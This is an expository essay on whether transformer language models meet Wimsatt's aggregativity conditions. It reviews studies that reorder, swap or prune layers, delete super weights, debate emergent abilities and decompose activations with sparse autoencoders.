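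Suppose the first block adds a fraction c of the second number to the first number, and the second block adds a fraction c of the first number to the second. Starting from (1, 1) with c = 1, the original order gives (2, 3) and the opposite order gives (3, 2). With c = 0.1, the results are (1.1, 1.11) and (1.11, 1.1). Reducing c by a factor of 10 reduces the difference between the two results by a factor of 100. If neither block changes any vector by more than 10 percent of its length, the two orders can differ by at most 2 percent of the length of the input.

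The skip connection, which carries the original vector past each block, is essential here. Without it, the two results would be W₂W₁ and W₁W₂, which may have nothing in common. The number of pairs of blocks that change order also matters. Swapping two neighbors changes one pair, reversing ten blocks changes all 45, and randomly shuffling ten blocks changes about half of the 45 on average.

Blocks can depend heavily on each other and still work in either order. An amplifier with a gain of 2 is a block with W = 1. Two of them in series have a total gain of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, where the last 1 is the cross term. The cross term is as large as either update but is the same in both orders.

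For real, nonlinear blocks, the cross term is the difference that the first block's update makes to the second block's update. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured it in seven language models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. Between the earliest available point in training and the end, its average length for neighboring layers rose from 0.30–0.43 times the length of the second layer's update to 0.52–0.80 times. The models' predictions also depended on the cross term. Subtracting it from the stream multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.3 to 218, compared with 1.2 to 18.6 for a random vector of the same length.

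*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It examines how each block responds to small changes in its input and finds that the strongest directions of neighboring blocks align little better than chance, except in the middle layers of a trained OLMo model, where the alignment peaks at 3.8 times the baseline. But two blocks can interact through many weaker directions, and small changes can miss an interaction, as they did in the one-neuron network. Neither study compares the cross terms for the two orders, so experiments that change the order are needed to determine whether it matters in trained models.

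### Transformer layers as painters

Sun, Pickett and colleagues ran the most varied set of such experiments in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024). They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom receives a canvas, adds some strokes or none, and passes it on. If all the painters understand one another's canvases, they should be able to work in a different order without ruining the picture.

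The experiments mainly used Llama2-7B, a 2023 Meta model with 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older Google model with 24 layers that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word. The weights stayed frozen, except that the standard BERT evaluation includes some fine-tuning (further training on the task), which gave that model a chance to adapt. Each variant changed only a stretch of middle layers and left the first and last few as they were. The table lists the variants from least to most harmful.

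| Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All run at once on the same input; their average output goes through them again, for three rounds in total |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled order (average of 10 shuffles) |
| Reverse order | They run from last to first |
| Parallel | All run at once on the same input, and their average output goes to the final layers |
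| Skip | None of them run |
| Middle repeat | Copies of the center layer replace all of them |

Performance declined gradually in every variant except the last, where it quickly fell to chance. The middle layers must therefore do different things, since otherwise copies of one could replace them all. But they still contribute something useful when run out of order, because both reordered versions did better than the version that skipped them. Sun and colleagues suggest that random order beats reverse order because any shuffle preserves at least as much of the original sequence as a complete reversal.

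Repeating a layer harms a model more than skipping the layers it replaces. Sun and colleagues compared the vectors inside Llama2-7B under both changes. With five layers skipped, the similarities among the remaining layers' vectors followed the same pattern as in the full model. With the center layer repeated, the vectors drifted further apart at each step, so the later layers received vectors unlike any in training.

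Running the middle layers in parallel removes their order altogether, since none receives another's update. Sun and colleagues found it curious that this did more damage than reversing the layers. Averaging may partly explain this. If ten layers run in parallel, the average contains only a tenth of each layer's update, so the total change to the stream is much too small. This would also help explain why looping reduces the damage, and why the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Sun and colleagues instead suggest that looping helps because some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input, just as a painter who adds wheels must first see a car. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

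The damage also depended on the task. Of the five benchmarks used for Llama2-7B, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and ARC (science exam questions) showed the steepest declines in most variants. Scores fell less on tests of common sense such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one example, the altered model set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 instead of $49.50.

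Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that mathematical reasoning needs steps in a certain order within a single forward pass. Scoring may exaggerate the effect, because a GSM8K answer has many tokens and an error in any of them can make it wrong. If each of 100 tokens has a 1 percent chance of a fatal error, only about 37 percent of answers avoid one. But scores on ARC, which is multiple choice, also fell steeply, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

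Mistral-7B, whose architecture resembles Llama's, gave similar results. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. The transformer architecture therefore does not guarantee tolerance to rearrangement.

### Swaps and shuffles in other models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes to more models. They swapped each pair of neighboring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and deleted layers one at a time. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy without further training, and those with more layers kept more of it. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbors did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues treat as evidence that some operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order.

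Changes at the ends of the network were much more disruptive. Moving or deleting the first layer left every model with very uncertain predictions. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in Pythia, although GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust in general because its training randomly switched off some activations, which encourages redundancy, and because its layers are smaller, but they did not test either explanation.

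Several years earlier, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues had found similar effects in BERT (*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, 2021). They used a 12-layer version trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 80 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. Swapping neighboring layers lowered its accuracy by only about 2 percent on average. Across all 66 possible swaps of two layers, swapping layers that were farther apart generally lowered accuracy more.

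They also held some layers in place and shuffled the rest, 100 times for each number of fixed layers. Median accuracy fell to chance only when three or fewer of the 12 layers stayed in place. Repeating any one layer 12 times also reduced accuracy to chance, as in Llama 2.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues trained small image classifiers with and without skip connections. In the plain classifier, swapping neighboring layers immediately reduced accuracy to chance, and adding normalization did not help. With skip connections, the same swaps made almost no difference. We would expect this from the two-block calculation, but the classifiers differ from BERT in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

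In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) shuffled BERT's layers after general training but before fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of a task. On average, the shuffled models did little better than a network that started from random weights, so the order of the layers was essential to what BERT had learned.

Zhao and colleagues had reported that further fine-tuning could repair much of the damage, and that some shuffled models matched or beat the original when at least five layers were kept fixed. But the two studies used different procedures. Zhao and colleagues shuffled models that had already learned the task, then retrained them on about 39,000 examples. Both studies suggest that a full shuffle does harm, and their results may simply show how much recovery is possible from different starting points.

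*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) shows that a full shuffle also clearly harms tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.650 when the layers ran in a shuffled order and to 0.682 when they ran in reverse. The original order did better than the shuffled order on 58 datasets and better than the reversed order on 56. Reversal did slightly less harm than shuffling here, unlike in Llama 2, so the number of layer pairs out of order does not reliably predict the damage.

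### Training for tolerance

Training can change how much the order of layers matters. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) continued training vision transformers, which classify images, while randomly reordering the layers for every batch. Before this training, ViT-B/16 scored 82.6 percent on the ImageNet benchmark with its layers in order and below 1 percent with all of them shuffled. Afterward, it scored 75.2 percent in the original order and 62.8 percent in arbitrary orders.

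Freiberger and colleagues found that each layer still adjusted its output according to its position in the sequence. This adjustment is why the network keeps much of its accuracy when its layers are reordered. Giving each layer its position as an extra input raised the accuracy for arbitrary orders by less than a percentage point, to 63.6 percent, so the incoming vectors apparently already carried enough information about position.

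Models can also tolerate rearrangement without any shuffling in training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) compares ordinary language models with models that start training with few layers and gain more as it proceeds. Both kinds tolerated swaps of single layers, except near the input. But swapping two groups of eight middle layers reduced the ordinary model to chance, while the grown models stayed above it. Swaps of up to four layers at a time hurt the grown models relatively little. Since the layers inside each group kept their order, these results are evidence that whole groups are exchangeable, but they don't test reordering within a group.

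In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, by contrast, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) make order part of the computation. Their model chooses a sequence of layers for each input. On sudoku and maze problems, different sequences carried out different solution strategies, and changing the sequence could force a strategy on a problem. In a multilingual version, the chosen order varied with the language and script. Here the same layers do different work in different arrangements, so shuffling them would destroy the distinction between strategies.

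### Trading places and standing in

The contrast between shuffled and repeated layers in Llama 2 suggests separating the two halves of Wimsatt's condition. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) does this for individual pairs of layers in newer models. An interchange swaps the positions of two layers, and both still run. A replacement overwrites one layer with a copy of the other, so the copied layer runs twice and the overwritten layer doesn't run.

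Garcia measures the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For replacement, the score is the larger of the divergences in the two directions. Garcia calls layers strongly similar if replacement scores below 0.05, and conditionally similar if it scores below 0.10. For example, changing a prediction from 50:50 to about 65:35 produces a divergence of 0.05, and changing it to about 71:29 produces 0.10. These thresholds can serve as values of Wimsatt's tolerance, although his theory gives no reason to prefer them.

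Interchanging two layers did no more damage than replacing one with another in any combination Garcia tested, but the gap varied between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighboring pairs scored below 0.05 even for replacement. In Pythia-1.4B, the best score was 0.023 for interchange and 0.107 for replacement. In Qwen3-8B, no replacement scored below 0.10. The gap grew during the training of two Pythia models, so training produces at least part of it.

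Two layers can trade places even when the contribution of each depends substantially on the other, as with the two amplifiers with a gain of 2. Garcia is therefore wrong to argue that such layers must contribute almost independently. A low interchange score shows only that the cross terms for the two orders are similar, or that the difference between them hardly affects the output. So small effects of order in the middle of a network are compatible with the large cross terms that Kim and Lim measured.

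These scores are also averages over prompts. In GPT-2-Medium, the replacement score for the closest pair, layers 4 and 5, averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25 on the worst of 100 prompts. A pair can therefore be equivalent within a tolerance of 0.05 on typical text but far exceed that tolerance on unusual text.

A strict equivalence class also requires that if layer 4 is equivalent to layer 5, and layer 5 to layer 6, then layer 4 is equivalent to layer 6. Approximate equivalence doesn't guarantee this, because small differences can accumulate. In GPT-2-Medium, layers 3 to 12 form a cluster in which most replacements score below 0.10, but the distances increase gradually away from the cluster's center. In BERT, swapping two neighboring layers lowers performance by about 2 percent, while shuffling nine of the 12 layers typically leaves the model performing no better than guessing.

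The exact classes in an ordinary transformer are therefore small or trivial. They consist of parts that keep all their connections when moved, or parts whose weights happen to match. If a loss of a few percent in accuracy is tolerated, neighboring middle layers form approximate classes whose members can be swapped one pair at a time. Whether one of these layers can also replace another depends on the model. In the language models that Lad and colleagues tested, the first layer belongs to neither kind of class. A tolerance that suits common-sense questions may also be too generous for arithmetic.

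## Adding and removing parts, and changing model size

Wimsatt's size-scaling condition lets a property change in value, but not in kind, when a system gains or loses parts. Researchers vary the size of neural networks either by pruning a trained network or by training separate networks of different sizes and comparing them. Pruning deletes some of a network's parts, usually to reduce the compute needed to run it. Only pruning tests the condition directly, because the remaining parts keep their weights, whereas separately trained networks have no weights in common.

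### Removing layers

Measured by perplexity, language models get worse slowly at first and then faster as they lose layers. A perplexity of 17 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 17 equally likely ones. *PIP* (2025), which proposes a way of choosing what to delete, gives these figures for OPT, a family of Meta language models:

| Model | Intact | 12.5% removed | About 21% removed | About 30% removed |
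|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

Training minimizes the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Removing the first 12.5 percent raises OPT-1.3B's loss by 0.19, the next 8 percent by 0.64, and the 8 percent after that by 0.94. The loss rises faster as more is removed, but none of these steps looks like an abrupt break. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes a similar curve for models that were pruned and then retrained to represent the meaning of text. Their final loss rose little until 30 to 40 percent of the model had been removed, and rose more steeply toward 90 percent.

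Scores on multiple-choice tests can fall more abruptly. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) deleted layers one at a time from Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B, each time removing the layer that changed the direction of the residual stream least. Accuracy held fairly steady until a certain number of layers were gone, then collapsed.

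To find out why, they converted the stream into logits after every layer and measured the margin between the correct option and the strongest wrong one, averaged over questions. In the intact models, this margin was usually negative in the early layers and turned positive at a particular depth: around layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B, and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Deleting layers after this depth did little harm, but once the deletions reached earlier layers, the margin stayed negative through to the output. Models whose margin turned positive later collapsed after fewer deletions (r = −0.96 across combinations of model and task).

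Shi and colleagues conclude that the pruned network is no longer deep enough to reach a decision. But in two of the models, the final margin had been falling steadily before it reached zero. Accuracy depends only on whether the right option comes out ahead, so a steady fall in the margin can produce a sudden fall in accuracy. The property therefore seems to change in kind when measured by accuracy, even though it mostly changes in value when measured by the margin.

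Fine-tuning partly restored the crossing in Llama3-8B with 12 of its 32 layers missing but failed with 13 or 14 missing, which is better evidence for a real limit. The limit holds only for the fairly brief fine-tuning tested.

The same experiments show that a network can tolerate the loss of either of two layers but not both. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of science questions, Llama3-8B scored 81.7 percent without layer 18, 82.7 percent without layer 19, and 65.7 percent without both. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, all three versions scored between 79 and 81 percent.

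### Arithmetic and long reasoning

Removing layers harms performance much more on tasks that need many steps. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The MMLU score declined gradually, but the AIME24 score was near zero by the time 10 percent of the layers had been removed.

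In their introduction, they report that the collapse occurs after a single layer is deleted, but their detailed results are milder. With one layer deleted and a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens, Qwen3-8B still solved about 48 percent of the problems, averaged over three pruning methods. Allowing more tokens still helped after one deletion, but not after two or three.

Many of the pruned models got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same long passage at least ten times. With one method of choosing which layers to delete, the share of looping answers rose from 10 percent in the intact Qwen3-8B to 40 percent after one deletion and 100 percent after two. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these loops without restoring the original performance. With a method that merges neighboring layers, the shares were only 3 and 10 percent. Looping therefore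 can't explain all of the damage.

As with the reordered layers, long answers may exaggerate the loss of skill because errors accumulate over the text. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially lowered both the log-probability of the right token and the share of problems on which the model ranked it first. The loss of arithmetic therefore does not come only from accumulated errors. Deleting a single layer had little effect on summarization, except when it made the model's text degenerate in general.

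With more layers removed, Llama's score fell from 79.3 to 0.9 percent on GSM8K, the word problems on which scores had dropped most when Sun and colleagues reordered layers. Fine-tuning all the remaining weights on solutions written by the intact model raised the score to 51.5 percent. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the three scores were 89.4, 2.1 and 65.2 percent.

On these results, summarization comes close to meeting the size-scaling condition for most single layers, while arithmetic arguably fails it. Arithmetic's partial recovery after fine-tuning isn't evidence that it meets the condition, because fine-tuning changes the remaining parts.

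### Deleting a single weight

The results differ again when the parts are individual weights. Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) found that 30 to 50 percent of a model's weights can be removed, smallest first and without retraining, before performance drops sharply. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites this result alongside Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that knowledge of a given kind of fact was spread over many neurons, and that switching off the neurons for one kind could affect knowledge of other kinds. Both findings suggest that no single weight should matter much.

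In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight, which they call a super weight, made Llama-7B produce gibberish. The table compares the effect of deleting the super weight with that of deleting the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight. Accuracy is the average over seven tests, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

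| Llama-7B | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with its main effect restored | 50.1 | 721 |

Yu and colleagues describe the lower accuracy as guessing, which is slightly too strong. On PIQA, for example, where guessing gives 50 percent, the damaged model still scored 59.9 percent. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, its score fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent.

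The super weight is in the matrix that an early MLP uses to write to the residual stream. One neuron in that MLP has an unusually high activation at a certain token, and the super weight multiplies it further. This puts an enormous number, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation, in one position of that token's vector. Because later layers only add to the stream, the number persists through the rest of the network, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight reduced the super activation by 75 percent.

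An enormous number in a token's vector matters because of normalization. The vector (1000, 3, 4) normalizes to about (1, 0.003, 0.004), and changing the 3 and the 4 hardly alters the result. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that tokens with such numbers therefore give later layers nearly identical inputs, whatever the text. Some attention heads learn to direct much of their attention to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) supports this by showing that removing what the first MLP adds to the opening token of LLaMA3 8B prevents attention sinks from forming anywhere in the network. One early weight can therefore affect many heads in many layers.

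Removing the super weight from Llama-7B mainly shifted its output toward very common words and punctuation. The probability of "the" about doubled, and the probability of a comma rose about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent, while the damaged model's first choice was "the", at 9.0 percent.

This mechanism explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the super activation, they recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The weight also affects the vectors of all the other tokens, and restoring the activation did not repair those effects.

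Its origin is less clear. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) finds that the weights through which MLPs write to the residual stream are no larger in layers that produce such spikes than in other layers, and that MLPs without gates also produce spikes. It attributes the spikes to tokens whose vectors happen to align with particular rows of the MLP's first weight matrix. Apple's summary of its research, *The Super Weight*, leaves open how training gives a few weights so much influence.

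Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13.1 to 47,951. In Mistral-7B, deleting one weight made perplexity too large to compute. They saw no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose the weights in those models by size, whereas Yu and colleagues look for spikes in activations. The super weight in Llama-7B is not its largest weight, so choosing by size may simply have missed the super weights in the other five models.

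The conclusion again depends on the readout. In OLMo-7B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier set of science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The model could no longer predict ordinary text, yet it still often ranked the right answer above three wrong ones.

The ability to produce coherent text therefore fails the size-scaling condition when the model is decomposed into weights, even though nearly every weight is dispensable on its own. Random testing would be unlikely to reveal this. Llama-7B has about seven billion weights, so deleting a million random weights, one at a time, would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including the super weight.

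### Adding parts

Wimsatt's condition also covers addition, which is harder to test because the result depends on how the new part's weights are chosen. If they are all zero, the part adds nothing to the stream and the network trivially stays the same. If they are copied from an existing layer, the part may push the stream outside the range the later layers were trained on, as the repeated layers did in Llama 2. If they come from further training, the result depends on what that training optimizes.

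*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes a small trained addition to OLMo-1B. After a super weight was deleted, training a small patch to one row of the damaged table recovered about 93 percent of the lost performance. The patch spread its effect over other weights in a different direction rather than recreating the deleted weight. No one appears to have reviewed or repeated this experiment. If the result holds up, the super weight is indispensable only while the rest of the network is unchanged.

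### Abilities that appear in larger models

Most claims about emergence in language models concern separately trained networks. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack, that large models have, and that no one could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a standard example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

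In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps can come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, every one of them must be right, and errors are independent. If p is the probability of getting one token right, the probability of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
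| Accuracy on the whole answer | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.60 to 0.70 barely changes the second row, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts success from about 0.11 to about 0.60. A model that improves steadily would seem to acquire the ability suddenly. This effect depends on token errors being independent. If all the errors fell in the same answers, success on whole answers would rise only from 0.80 to 0.95, the same as accuracy per token.

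The same reasoning fits the addition example fairly well. If a sum has three digits and the errors are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the middle one. For each tenfold increase in size, per-digit accuracy rises by about 0.64 between the first two models and 0.44 between the last two, so the improvement does not accelerate. The jump from 8 to 80 percent still matters to someone who needs correct sums. The calculation is rough, since some sums have four digits and an error in carrying can spoil two digits at once.

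Later work suggests that the choice of score does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of size, and includes versions saved partway through training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, accuracy began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. The same was true of two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in predicted probabilities.

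The measure is less likely to be the cause here. When a model divides its probability evenly among four options, each gets 0.25, and a small rise in one option's logit increases its probability at three quarters of the maximum rate. A flat stretch near 0.25 would then mean that the right option's logit was not rising relative to the others on average. But this result concerns a threshold in loss, and it doesn't imply that abilities appear at a particular number of parameters.

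A different explanation is that larger models are better at using examples in a prompt. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of this skill, memory and knowledge of language. On that view, an addition score may jump because the model has begun to use the worked examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

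However this debate ends, a jump in ability between model sizes is not by itself a failure of Wimsatt's condition. Each model was trained from scratch, so the two may add numbers by different methods. The model with 13 billion parameters is not the larger one with 162 billion parameters removed. Similarly, comparing a five-stage amplifier with a separately designed fifty-stage one would not show what happens when someone removes 45 stages from the second.

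Smooth scaling is not evidence of aggregativity, because loss can decline along a predictable curve as models get larger even if removing one particular weight from each model would make its performance collapse.

Pruning followed by long retraining falls between the two kinds of comparison, since the small network inherits weights from the large one but then changes them. In the experiments on text encoders, the final loss depended more on how many parameters remained than on what share of the layers they represented. After enough retraining, a pruned network's history may matter less than its size. But retraining does not always restore the original model's performance. Shrestha and colleagues examined Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that was retrained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half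 of the original model's score.

### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues object to the whole debate about jumps. They say that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), equate emergence with the sudden appearance of an ability. In complexity science, they argue, a system has emergent properties if it can be described in a new, coarser way that leaves out the microscopic details and still predicts what the system will do. Their example is fluid dynamics, which predicts the flow of water from quantities such as pressure, without following any molecule. Emergence by this definition doesn't require an abrupt change.

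They list five conditions and apply the term when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling.** Adding generic components produces a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organization calls for a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them.
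4. **Novel bases.** It develops an internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. **Generalization.** What it acquires on one task helps it with others.

Test scores alone cannot establish these conditions, because each concerns what happens inside the network. The requirement is stricter for a trained network than for a fluid, because training adjusts every weight to produce the behavior, whereas water molecules are all alike and nobody designed them to flow. A network might have learned a separate response for each kind of case, with no simpler description of what it does.

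One of their candidates is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activations represented the state of the board, even though its training data didn't include it. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case unsettled because a later study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because they think the evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves is weak.

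Krakauer and colleagues' criteria for emergence can lead to the opposite conclusion from Wimsatt's. They count a fluid's total mass as emergent because it belongs to the coarser description, whereas Wimsatt does not count mass or other conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and net charge, as emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also consider a program that does nothing useful until someone adds its last control loop. They don't count the result as emergent, despite the sudden improvement, because the program has no simpler description than before. The result is emergent by Wimsatt's criteria, because removing the loop would destroy the program's new ability.

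## Decomposing activations into features and recombining them

Wimsatt's reaggregation condition concerns regrouping the parts of a system. When the parts are SAE features, the condition can apply to the activation vector or to the predictions the network makes from it, and whether the condition holds depends on which of the two is considered.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE's encoder gives each feature a score by multiplying the activation by a row of weights and adding an offset. It sets negative scores to zero and, in the common TopK design, keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. If x is the activation, zᵢ the scores and dᵢ the directions, then

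x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e,

where b is a fixed offset and e is the error, which training tries to make short on average. For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 3,072 features, at most 64 of them active at once, to describe vectors of 768 numbers.

Suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It has no offsets, uses the same directions to encode and decode, and keeps only the largest score. The activation (3, 4) gets scores of 3, 4 and 5. The encoder keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4) again.

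When several features are active, adding the terms of the equation in any grouping gives the same x, so the condition holds for the vector by construction. It would hold even for a useless dictionary, because e makes up any difference between x and the sum of the other terms.

The encoder, however, is not additive. In an earlier example, a head wrote (3, 0) to the stream and an MLP wrote (0, 4). Encoding these vectors separately activates the first feature at 3 and the second at 4, but encoding their sum activates only the third. So a researcher can't find the features of an activation by pooling the features of the component outputs that make it up.

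### The cost to the network's predictions

To test behavior, researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the network. Delisle and Tan did this at the middle layer of nine models. The table shows the increases in loss for six of them, also converted to perplexity. The last two columns show the share of the activations' variance that the SAEs failed to reproduce, first in total and then excluding the single direction in which the activations vary most.

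| Model | Original loss | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity | Variance missed | Missed outside main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 8.4% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 11.4% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 26.9% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 12.2% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
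| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 8.4% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The SAE for Qwen reproduces nearly all of the total variance in the model's activations, yet replacing the activations with its reconstructions harms performance more than the same replacement does in Gemma. Total variance is misleading here because the very large activations behind attention sinks put 99.9 percent of Qwen's variance in one direction. The SAE reproduces that direction almost exactly but loses a third of the remaining variance.

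These SAEs are small, and Delisle and Tan trained each on only five million tokens, so better ones may increase the loss less. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 300 to 500 million tokens and reported the share of loss recovered. On this scale, deleting the activation usually counts as 0 percent and keeping the original as 100. Their ordinary TopK SAEs recovered 99.3 percent for GPT-2, 98.8 for Gemma-2-2B and 97.1 for two Pythia models. These scores overstate how well the SAEs preserve performance because deleting the activation raises the loss so much. If deletion raises the loss by 10, recovering 99 percent still leaves an increase of 0.1, or about 10 percent in perplexity.

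Regrouping the terms causes none of this damage. If a researcher adds e back, the network receives its original vector and behaves exactly as before, however the terms were grouped. The experiments show that the list of features is incomplete without e, which nobody can interpret.

### What the error contains

If an SAE has no feature for some direction, the activation's component along that direction ends up in the error. A linear function of the activation can predict this part of the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such functions for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

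The remainder, which they call nonlinear error, seems harder to eliminate. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size, provided the number of active features didn't change. Finding better scores for an existing dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

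Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of one Gemma SAE's error, which were about equally large. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the linear part and 59 percent of the nonlinear part unexplained, a fairly small difference. The researchers suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features and may partly consist of nonlinear functions of known ones. If so, bigger dictionaries alone won't remove it. Outside the middle layers, nonlinear error did fall somewhat, so the evidence for a permanent floor is weaker there.

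The network uses this residue. Restoring either part of the error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn different features. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30 percent of features in Llama-3-8B recurred between runs. Between 47 and 66 percent of features recurred in their own SAEs. They counted a feature as recurring if its cosine similarity with a direction in the other SAE was at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular).

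In GPT-2 and four other models, Delisle and Tan found that the features that mattered most to the network were less likely to recur in another run than features chosen at random. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. Of the top 50, 43 to 48 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

The explanation is that an SAE can build one strong direction in many ways. Take the activation (6, 0, 0). One dictionary can write it as

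5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8, 0),

and another as

5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, 0, −0.8).

Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector exactly with two features, but the cosine similarity between any feature of one and any feature of the other is only 0.36. Removing one feature from the first dictionary leaves (3, ±4, 0), which has half of the intended vector and a sideways component of 4 that the removed feature had cancelled. Removing both features leaves no sideways component. A feature can therefore look important because removing it leaves its partner's sideways component uncancelled. In four models, removing only the sideways parts of the top features reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage.

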